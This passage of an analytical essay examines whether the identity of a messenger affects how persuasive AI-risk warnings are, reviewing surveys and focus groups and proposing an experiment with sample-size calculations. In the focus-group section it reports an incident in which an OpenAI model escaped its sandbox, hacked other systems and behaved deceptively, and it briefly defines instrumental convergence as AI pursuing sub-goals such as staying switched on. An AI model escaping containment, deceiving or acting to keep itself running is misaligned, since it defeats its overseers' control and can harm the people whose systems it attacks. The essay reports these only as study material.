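Field did ask about the danger before and after, and assigned the readings at random. The survey drew 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, about two-thirds of them academics, and 87 got past the reading. Each read one of four texts:

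- an excerpt by Stuart Russell that summarises fears about alignment;
- *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, in which the computer scientist Bill Joy warns mainly about other technologies;
- part of *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI;
- a WIRED article on preventing the malicious use of AI, which mentions neither extinction nor human-level AI and served as a baseline.

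Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", on five-point scales. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The readings did not differ significantly in their effects, although participants found Russell's excerpt the most plausible and convincing. Field remarks that participants generally received expert-backed perspectives better than alarmist scenarios or media pieces.

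Random assignment made the readers comparable, but not the texts. The difference between the people who read Russell and the people who read Joy is

(Russell's name − Joy's name) + (Russell's text − Joy's text),

where each term stands for an effect on the reader. Since nobody read Russell's words under Joy's name, the data contain only the sum. If Russell's name were worth 0.3 points more than Joy's and his text 0.3 points less, the groups would finish level, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that neither the name nor the text mattered. A larger sample would estimate the sum more precisely without splitting it.

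How well Russell did also depended on which other authors were included. In the pilot he tied for fourth, behind three authors who were not in Field's survey. Neither ranking measures how much difference his name made.

With about 22 people for each text, Field's survey could have detected only large differences. Answers to the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated had a standard deviation of 1.19. If people's answers before and after reading correlate at 0.8, a survey of this size needs a true difference of about 0.64 points between two texts to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is more than a third of the gap between AI safety researchers and academics on the same statement (1.57 against 3.27), which is a lot to expect from five minutes of reading.

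Field interprets the small changes as a sign that experts hold robust worldviews and may be defensive about them, but the readings may also have been too weak to change anyone's opinion. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment on wording in which some participants read a "Doomsday" packet of articles about severe risks from AI, to check whether a single reading session could shift opinions at all. Field had a neutral text for comparison, but no text already known to change experts' opinions.

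The comments Field published suggest that readers reacted to more than the author. One objected to the style, complaining of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another objected to the argument as naive extrapolation from a graph. But a reader who already distrusts an author may look harder for such faults.

Field also found that 63% of the experts surveyed had at most heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Many of them were therefore poorly placed to judge how well Russell or Aschenbrenner understood alignment, though they could easily judge standing in machine learning. When such a reader calls an author competent, she may be rating his reputation in machine learning. Oldmeadow and colleagues thought shared identity makes this leap from one domain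 to another easier.

### Company heads and a real incident

In the summer of 2026 the research firm Engagious tested the heads of AI companies as messengers to the public. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people record their reactions to a message by turning a dial up or down as it plays.

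In the first round, at the end of July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

This difference between audiences does not establish a difference between messengers, because everyone heard the script with the same names. Liberals might have been just as convinced by an unattributed warning, in which case the names added nothing for them. Conservatives might have been even less convinced without the names. The three men also differ in their politics and their companies, so even an effect of naming them together would not show which of them produced it.

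People also disagree about why company heads give warnings. In Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), the former technology executive Steve Dowling attributed the warnings to a mix of fundraising, self-justification, attention-seeking and ego. Paul Keary, who runs the consultancy Teneo, said that some executives see them as a sign of genuine concern. If conservatives in the focus groups leaned towards Dowling's explanation and liberals towards Keary's, the gap between the two groups would be a difference in trust. But the gap could equally come from a difference in how plausible they already found the danger.

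Before the second round, in mid-August, Engagious rewrote the script, replacing the three names with the story of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says people no longer dismissed future dangers as fearmongering.

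A full comparison would have needed four scripts, as the table shows.

| | With the incident | Without the incident |
|---|---|---|
| **With the three names** | Not tested | First round |
| **Without the three names** | Second round | Not tested |

Like the comparison between an ML researcher and a lay person, the two rounds differ in more than one way, so they cannot separate the effect of removing the names from the effect of adding the incident. If the names had lowered conservatives' scores by 5 points and the incident raised them by 10, the second script would gain 15, and the whole gain would seem to come from the incident. Between the rounds, Engagious also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better, and openly admitted that the dangers sound like science fiction. The summary gives neither the number of participants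 nor the dial scores, so we cannot tell how far the change exceeds the usual variation between focus groups.

The incident probably did help. A listener who hears that AI might one day escape control has to rely on somebody's judgement, but others can check an escape that has already happened. Lupia listed verification among the things that can substitute for trust in a speaker, so a concrete incident should make the messenger matter less. Engagious could have tested this by adding the names to the second script.

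In the first round, participants supported six policies on AI, such as requiring laboratories to report worrying incidents, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. An experimenter who measured only support for regulation could therefore miss a messenger who had changed people's minds about the danger, or wrongly credit one who had not.

### The same text from a scientist or a journalist

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, varied the source while keeping the text almost identical. Their preregistered experiment had 2,142 American participants. About four-fifths read a paragraph on AI and the environment, and the rest read nothing. The paragraph gave either good news, that AI could cut energy use in buildings, or bad news, that AI could come to use as much electricity as a whole country. Each version cited either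 a scientist's work or a news article as its source.

The table shows how far each version moved people, compared with those who read nothing. Every outcome runs from −100 to 100.

| Outcome | Good news, scientist | Good news, news article | Bad news, scientist | Bad news, news article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Belief that AI helps the environment** | +20.4 | +20.7 | −28.4 | −30.4 |
| **Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies** | −2.5 | −6.0 | +7.6 | +3.3 |
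| **Support for subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling** | +14.5 | +16.4 | −4.5 | −8.1 |
| **Belief that AI will be good for humanity** | −0.7 | +4.3 | −10.1 | −10.9 |

The content had a large effect on the first outcome, moving it about 25 points on average in the direction of the text. The source had almost no effect, with the scientist about 1 point less persuasive than the news article, averaged over good and bad news. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that the true difference is between about 6 points less and 4 points more.

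Brodeur and colleagues found a significant difference between the two sources on only one outcome, preference for fridges with AI, where good news had more effect when it came from a scientist (p = 0.036). With 14 outcomes and two kinds of news, there are 28 such comparisons, so chance alone would produce one or two results like that. The results for stricter rules are more suggestive. People who read about a scientist supported the rules about 4 points more than those who read about a news article, whether the news was good or bad. But the margin of error is slightly larger than that difference, which may well be due to chance.

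The experiment is good evidence that this particular label made little difference, but it doesn't establish that messengers in general make little difference. One version began its claims with "According to a recent scientific study" and the other with "According to a recent news article". Neither included a messenger's name, face or career. The news article also reported scientists' findings, with the same figures, so a reader could reasonably think that both versions relied on the same experts. Hovland and Weiss's experiment, by contrast, used sources that readers could easily tell apart, such as Oppenheimer and Pravda.

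Participants seem to have noticed the source. When Brodeur and colleagues asked at the end what the study was about, people who had read the news versions were more likely to answer "Media Bias" than people who had read the scientist versions. The readers of the news versions apparently thought about bias but were still persuaded.

The source may have added little because the text already gave precise figures. In Hahn and colleagues' energy drink experiment, a better source had a clear benefit only when the argument was of middling strength. The text included an estimate that AI in every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland, which is more specific than most warnings about superintelligence can be.

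The experiment's main limitation for separating identity from expertise is that neither source belonged to the participants' own group. Scientists and journalists are both outsiders to most Americans, so the experiment varied something like competence or trustworthiness, but not shared identity. It was also about electricity, so its result may not carry over to a claim about extinction.

Brodeur and colleagues cite one similar result. Hafner, Elmes and Read (2019) varied the knowledge and trustworthiness of the people recommending energy-efficient heating, and found that the messenger made no difference while the framing of the message had a substantial effect. Both null results about messengers come from energy questions on which the advice threatened nobody's profession.

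The good-news and bad-news paragraphs differed in topic as well as verdict, since one was about buildings and the other about AI in general. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge this difference, which complicates the comparison between good and bad news. It does not affect the comparison between sources, because each source delivered both paragraphs.

### Trust ratings and persuasion

Before reading anything, participants in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment rated how much they trusted information from various sources. In the group that read no text, scientists averaged 74 out of 100 and the news media 47. Despite this 27-point difference in trust, the news media were about 1 point more persuasive than scientists.

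Much of what people say about messengers on AI rests on ratings of this kind. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published the survey. Asked whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety, people most often chose AI researchers at universities, followed by international bodies, AI researchers at non-profit organisations and independent technology journalists. One in five trusted nobody. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) likewise reports that people trust independent scientists most and do not trust chief executives.

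A trust rating does not measure what people believe after hearing a message. In the vaccine experiment, the speaker with the lower rating was at least as persuasive. Trust ratings alone therefore do not establish that a university researcher would be the best person to deliver a warning, or a chief executive the worst.

In the simple model of alarms, a distrusted messenger can be more persuasive than a trusted one, depending on which lie the reader suspects. The table compares three messengers for a reader who puts the chance of danger at 10% and assumes, as before, that an honest but ignorant messenger raises the alarm half the time.

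| Messenger | Competence | Trustworthiness | Chance of an alarm if dishonest | Belief after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University researcher | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 41% |
| Chief executive who would hide a danger | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 48% |
| Chief executive who profits from fear | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 15% |

A survey would record the same low trust in both executives, although one is more persuasive than the researcher and the other is much less persuasive. A warning's effect depends on whether people would believe this person when he says that AI is dangerous, which a general question about trust does not measure.

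A rating also can't show where the trust comes from. University researchers may top the list because people think they know more, because they have no financial stake in AI companies, or because people find them more congenial than executives. In Bryson Gillette's survey, the respondents who knew least about what AI can do trusted company executives and engineers as much as they trusted university researchers. Perhaps they gave more weight to hands-on knowledge, or knew less about the companies' interests.

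People may not need to trust anyone's guidance on AI safety to be concerned about AI. Of the people who were very concerned about its long-term effects, 30% trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, compared with about 20% of all adults. A survey taken at a single moment can't show whether the worried people who trusted nobody became worried without a guide they considered reliable, or whether their worry made them suspicious of everyone involved.

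### Tests that change the theme

Most of the larger tests leave out the messenger. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), from the Seismic Foundation and its partners, reports a test of 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Researchers asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. The jobs theme ranked first, children second and existential risk last.

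The test varied the topic of the message, so it provides little evidence about messengers. Even if existential risk is the weakest theme, campaigners cannot conclude that the scientists who warn about it are poor messengers, because nobody compared a scientist's warning about extinction with anyone else's or gave a scientist a message about jobs.

The method also yields only relative scores. People had to pick a best and a worst message each time, so the scores could have been identical whether all 18 messages made people far more willing to act or none made any difference. Existential risk came last because people preferred the other messages, but it could still have had a considerable effect.

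With three messages for each theme, a single one can also move the average. One of the mental health messages was written in the voice of someone who had used AI as a therapist and come to doubt what was real. When Trippenbach and colleagues left it out, the theme's average rose to about zero. Because the message had a recognisable speaker, people may have rejected the speaker, the story or the wording.

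Some messages appealed to consensus or to what other people think, which is the closest the test comes to a cue about sources. On jobs and children, messages that described the risk did better than these appeals. But each tactic needed its own wording, so the text changed along with the tactic, as it did in Gates and Burns's pilot.

Authority figures have repeatedly warned about extinction since ChatGPT appeared, most prominently in a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety published in 2023, yet online searches for "AI extinction" have stayed very low. In a separate argument, Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this to the theme of extinction. The cause could instead be the messengers, or the warnings may have persuaded people who saw no need to search for more. The share of people who say they worry about losing control of AI has stayed around 60%, which is consistent with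 any of these explanations.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested themes with random assignment and far larger samples. According to Neuroscience News, they ran three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, showing some of them headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk and others headlines about present harms such as discrimination. The design suits their question of whether stories about catastrophic risk reduce concern about present harms. Like the Seismic Foundation's test, however, it can't show how the messenger affects credibility, because the experiments varied the story.

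When everyone at an event hears the same speakers, we may learn nothing about the speakers from how the audience's views change. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who attended a talk and a two-sided conversation at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development leads to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

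The speakers' expertise seems to have impressed newcomers but not fellow experts. But newcomers were also hearing many of the arguments for the first time, while the experts had presumably heard them already and made up their minds. Because everyone heard the same speakers, both explanations predict the same survey answers. The attendees had also chosen to come, and without a comparison group, some of the rise could have come from being surveyed twice in one evening on a subject everyone in the room was discussing.

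The table sets out what each test varied and what stands in the way of reading it as evidence about messengers.

| Test | Audience | What varied | What changed along with it, or was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and Burns | 28 machine-learning researchers | Introductions to AI safety | Author, style and content; ratings of the reading, not of the danger |
| Field | 87 AI experts who got past the reading | Four readings, assigned at random | Author, style, topic and argument; too few people to detect modest effects |
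| Engagious | Focus groups of American liberals and conservatives | Three company heads' warnings, then a real incident | Messenger and evidence swapped together; other changes to the script; no control group |
| Brodeur and colleagues | 2,142 American adults | Scientist or news article; good or bad news | Text held nearly constant between sources, but a faint label, and neither source from the readers' own group |
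| Bryson Gillette | 2,000 American adults | Nothing; people named whom they trust | No comparison of warnings; competence, honesty and identity combined |
| Washington AI Network | More than 1,500 American adults | Nothing; people rated their trust | The same |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 American adults | Theme and wording of 18 messages | No comparison of messengers; relative scores only |
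| Hoes and Gilardi | More than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain | Headlines about catastrophic or present risks | Content changed, messenger not varied |
| *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* | Survey participants | Human-like or neutral wording; a separate packet on severe risks | Wording and content changed, messenger not varied |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | 89 people at a Harvard event | Nothing; answers before and after | Speakers and arguments the same for everyone; self-selected audience; no control group |

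## A test that could separate the two for AI warnings

Brodeur and colleagues kept a text almost constant while changing its source, but neither source belonged to the readers' own group. A similar experiment could distinguish the three views of shared membership if it also varied the source's group. The design below, which uses machine-learning researchers as the audience, is a proposal and has not been run.

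### One warning, nine attributions

Every participant reads the same short warning, which has to make sense coming from anyone. According to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Evan Hubinger wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" The "we" marks him as an insider, so an experimenter couldn't attribute the sentence to a risk analyst. Jacob Coxon's prediction that "These will soon be superhuman systems that can hack anything" would work better, because it is about the technology rather than his colleagues. The warning also shouldn't blame the field, since people tend to prefer a critic who blames his or her own side, whichever side that is.

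A description of the author varies three attributes independently:

- **Competence.** The author correctly predicted the results of either 18 or 10 out of 20 pass-or-fail tests of whether developers could keep AI systems under control. Guessing would give about 10.
- **Membership.** The author either publishes at the main machine-learning conferences or assesses risks for an insurer and has never worked in the field.
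- **Financial interest.** The author either owns part of a firm that sells safety audits to AI companies or earns nothing from AI.

An audit firm is a better choice for the third attribute than an AI company, because readers disagree about whether AI companies benefit when the public is afraid of AI or when it is calm. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, in an interview filmed by the non-profit Palisade Research, urged people to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. Her salary could be a reason to exaggerate the danger or to play it down, whereas the owner of an audit firm has a clear reason to exaggerate it.

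The three attributes combine to give eight descriptions. A ninth version names no author, to show whether naming a member raises agreement or naming an outsider lowers it.

The experimenter asks participants how likely they think a catastrophe is and which policies they support, both before and after they read the warning. Deutsch and Gerard's students seemed to feel bound by judgments they had just written down, so she should collect the first answers a few weeks before the warning to reduce this effect.

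A separate sample of machine-learning researchers judges the authors without reading the warning. Each rater sees an author's job and financial interest, estimates the chance that he is competent to judge whether AI can be controlled, and estimates it again after seeing his record of predictions. Raters also say whether he seems honest, means well and is "one of us". If each rater judges one author, the experimenter needs about 785 raters for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between members and outsiders.

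### What each view predicts

| Comparison | Membership is only evidence | Membership persuades by itself | The group decides who is an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Member's lead after removing the part due to perceived competence and trustworthiness** | None | Some remains | None, because the lead is already in the competence ratings |
| **How much a strong record multiplies the odds that raters give of competence** | The same for both authors | The same for both authors | Less for the outsider |
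| **How much a strong record adds to persuasion when neither author has a financial interest** | About the same, if readers trust both equally | About the same | Less for the outsider |
| **Member's lead when both have a weak record and a financial interest** | Small | Some remains | Small or none |

The first comparison estimates the effect of identity apart from credibility. Suppose members lead outsiders by 3 points and a strong record adds 5 points. Suppose also that membership raises perceived competence a fifth as much as a strong record does. Perceived competence then accounts for about 1 point of the members' lead. If a similar calculation with the financial interest attributes another point to trustworthiness, the remaining point is the estimated effect of identity. This method requires the same assumptions as the earlier calculation with two labels for expertise.

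The second comparison is needed because a reader who treats membership only as evidence may also rate an outsider below a member with the same record. In the earlier example, the record multiplied the odds by six for both authors, but the researcher still ended at 90% and the analyst at 60%. That gap therefore doesn't show that the reader discounted the analyst's record. If her group's standards made the record count for less in an outsider, it might only double the analyst's odds, raising him from 20% to 33%.

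More than one view may be right. Researchers could discount an outsider's record and also favour a colleague they consider no more credible. The results would then match the second view in the first row and the third view in the next two.

### How small the effect of a label can be

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans a message in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The label made no significant difference, although 92% of the participants who saw a label believed it.

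In Gallegos and colleagues' 2025 preprint, messages with the AI label were 1.0 point less persuasive than those with the human label, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more. Leaving out participants who had not believed the label widened the gap to 1.8 points, just short of significance (p = 0.063). But this removed 74 people from the human-label group and only 29 from the AI-label group, so the remaining groups may have differed in ways other than the label.

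Both labels called the author an expert, so the comparison was roughly between a human and a non-human with the same stated competence. On that reading, a very large difference in group membership had little effect. However, few people reading about college sport think of themselves as humans rather than machines, and Wyer found that a shared group mattered only when it was relevant to the issue. Gallegos and colleagues also chose policies on which people were unlikely to have firm opinions, and they suggest that factual, logical messages may persuade people regardless of who seems to have written them.

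In that study, 39% of the participants who saw no author label thought a person had written the message, and 31% thought an AI had. Machine-learning researchers who read an anonymous warning will probably also guess at its source, so the experimenter should ask them who or what they thought wrote it.

### How many researchers the test needs

Let σ be the standard deviation of participants' answers and δ the difference the experimenter wants to detect. With equal groups, a 5% two-sided test and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size), the number of people needed for a main effect is

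N = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ².

For a 3-point difference on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, this gives about 2,200 people. An interaction of the same size, such as a strong record adding 6 points for a member and 3 for an outsider, needs four times as many, or about 8,700.

Varying financial interest as well doesn't increase the number of participants needed for a main effect, because each participant contributes to all three comparisons. The version without an author needs about 1,100 more participants, to compare with the 1,100 or so who read a member's warning. Testing whether a financial interest changes the interaction between competence and membership by 3 points would take about 35,000 participants.

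Surveys of AI researchers are much smaller than that. The research project AI Impacts has surveyed authors at leading AI venues since 2016, and its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 1,580 respondents in the latest round. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the project invited 19,874 people to that round in December 2024 and received 2,052 replies, some from people it had invited by mistake. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses to a survey sent to 99,516 authors of AI papers. A Cybernews survey in October 2026 reached only 103 researchers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

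Measuring opinions beforehand makes effects considerably easier to detect, because much of the variation in people's final answers comes from what they already thought. The margins of error in Gallegos and colleagues' preprint imply a standard deviation of about 15 points after adjustment for earlier support. With that standard deviation, detecting a 3-point main effect requires about 800 people, and detecting an interaction of the same size requires about 3,100. The table shows the smallest interaction detectable with 80% power at each survey's sample size.

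| Survey | Researchers | Standard deviation of 25 | Standard deviation of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 | 4.3 points | 2.6 points |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 5.3 points | 3.2 points |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,580 | 7.0 points | 4.2 points |
| Cybernews | 103 | 28 points | 17 points |

Without the earlier answers, sending more invitations would hardly solve the problem. At O'Donovan and colleagues' response rate, 8,700 usable responses would take about 203,000 invitations, but they identified only 165,226 authors. The number of people who answer a particular question can also be lower than the total number of respondents. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, compared language models' answers with those of researchers in one of the largest surveys, and had 1,321 researchers' answers about extinction.

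If membership matters as little as the label did in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, these samples are far too small. Even with a standard deviation of 15, detecting a 1-point main effect takes about 7,100 people, and an interaction of that size takes about 28,000. With 2,200 participants and a standard deviation of 25, an estimate of zero would still be compatible with a member's lead of up to 2 points, so the experimenter should decide in advance how small a lead to count as no lead.

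She could show each researcher four warnings, each about a different danger and by a different author. About 800 researchers could then supply the 3,100 readings needed to detect a 3-point interaction. But researchers who see four authors in a row may notice what changes and try to appear impartial.

A few high answers can also distort an average probability estimate. In AI Impacts' latest survey, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power was about 18%, but Portfolio reports that only 26% of researchers gave 25% or more. In an experiment, a few participants who jump from 5% to 80% could produce most of a 3-point rise in the average. The experimenter should therefore also ask how strongly participants agree with statements about the danger, and report how many people changed their answers as well as by how much.

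### Experts from outside and insiders without expertise

Some of the eight descriptions will seem odd. For example, a reader may wonder why anyone would publish a warning from a researcher whose predictions were no better than chance. The experimenter could explain that she had invited people with varied backgrounds and records to comment on the risks of AI. Insiders who know little about controlling AI are common enough in reality. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed people who had published AI papers, including scientists who only apply AI in other fields, and about a quarter said their jobs did not mostly involve AI.

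A highly competent outsider is harder to make believable than an equally competent insider. Readers may doubt that an insurer's analyst could predict the tests so well, or decide that anyone who can must really be a machine-learning researcher. Either reaction could be mistaken for a group's refusal to recognise outside expertise. Suppose a strong record adds 5 points for any author whom readers believe to have it. If all readers believe the insider's record but 40% don't believe the outsider's, it adds 5 points for the insider and an average of 3 for the outsider. This would appear as a 2-point interaction, even though everyone who believed the outsider's record gave it full weight.

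The raters should therefore say how plausible they find each description, so that the experimenter can rewrite the implausible ones before the main study, for example by adding that the analyst spent ten years assessing the safety of automated control systems. Excluding participants afterwards because they did not believe a description would bring back the problem in Gallegos and colleagues' filtered analysis.

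Rare combinations also affect how to interpret the average effect. If membership adds 6 points for competent authors and 1 for the others, its main effect is 3.5 points in an experiment that shows both kinds equally often. But if 90% of the people who actually give such warnings are competent, the average effect among them is 5.5 points. That figure is more useful to someone choosing among the people available.

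### Invented authors and real ones

An experimenter who invents the authors can combine attributes freely but has to deceive participants. Gallegos and colleagues deceived theirs to some extent, since an AI model had generated every message and the human label was false. They told participants the truth at the end, but the research on retracted reports shows that a correction may not remove every effect of a warning.

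Deception is riskier with machine-learning researchers than with the general public. Researchers can search for an invented colleague's papers and find none. Only about one in ten answered AI Impacts' last survey, and if word spread that someone had tricked them, fewer might answer the next one. The experimenter could instead ask participants to imagine that the author has a certain background. This avoids deception, but people may not respond to an imaginary colleague as they would to a real one.

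An experimenter could also name real people who endorse the same text. More than 1,250 AI researchers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter calling for ways to slow AI development, according to Information Age's *'Superhuman' AI agents are actively stealing your data*. She could truthfully name any of them as a supporter of the letter. But neither these researchers nor Palisade's twelve interviewees, who all work or have worked at leading AI companies, include the outsiders she needs. She would have to find analysts with strong records who were willing to sign, as well as insiders with weak records. Using several people for each description would keep the result from depending on one person's reputation.

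Real signatories would still differ in ways she didn't choose. She could avoid this by finding one person who had done both machine-learning research and risk analysis, and telling some participants only about the first career and others only about the second. Every statement would be true, but the omission would mislead participants who took the analyst for an outsider, so she would have to explain it afterwards. Because his record is real, she could vary only whether participants saw it, not how strong it was.
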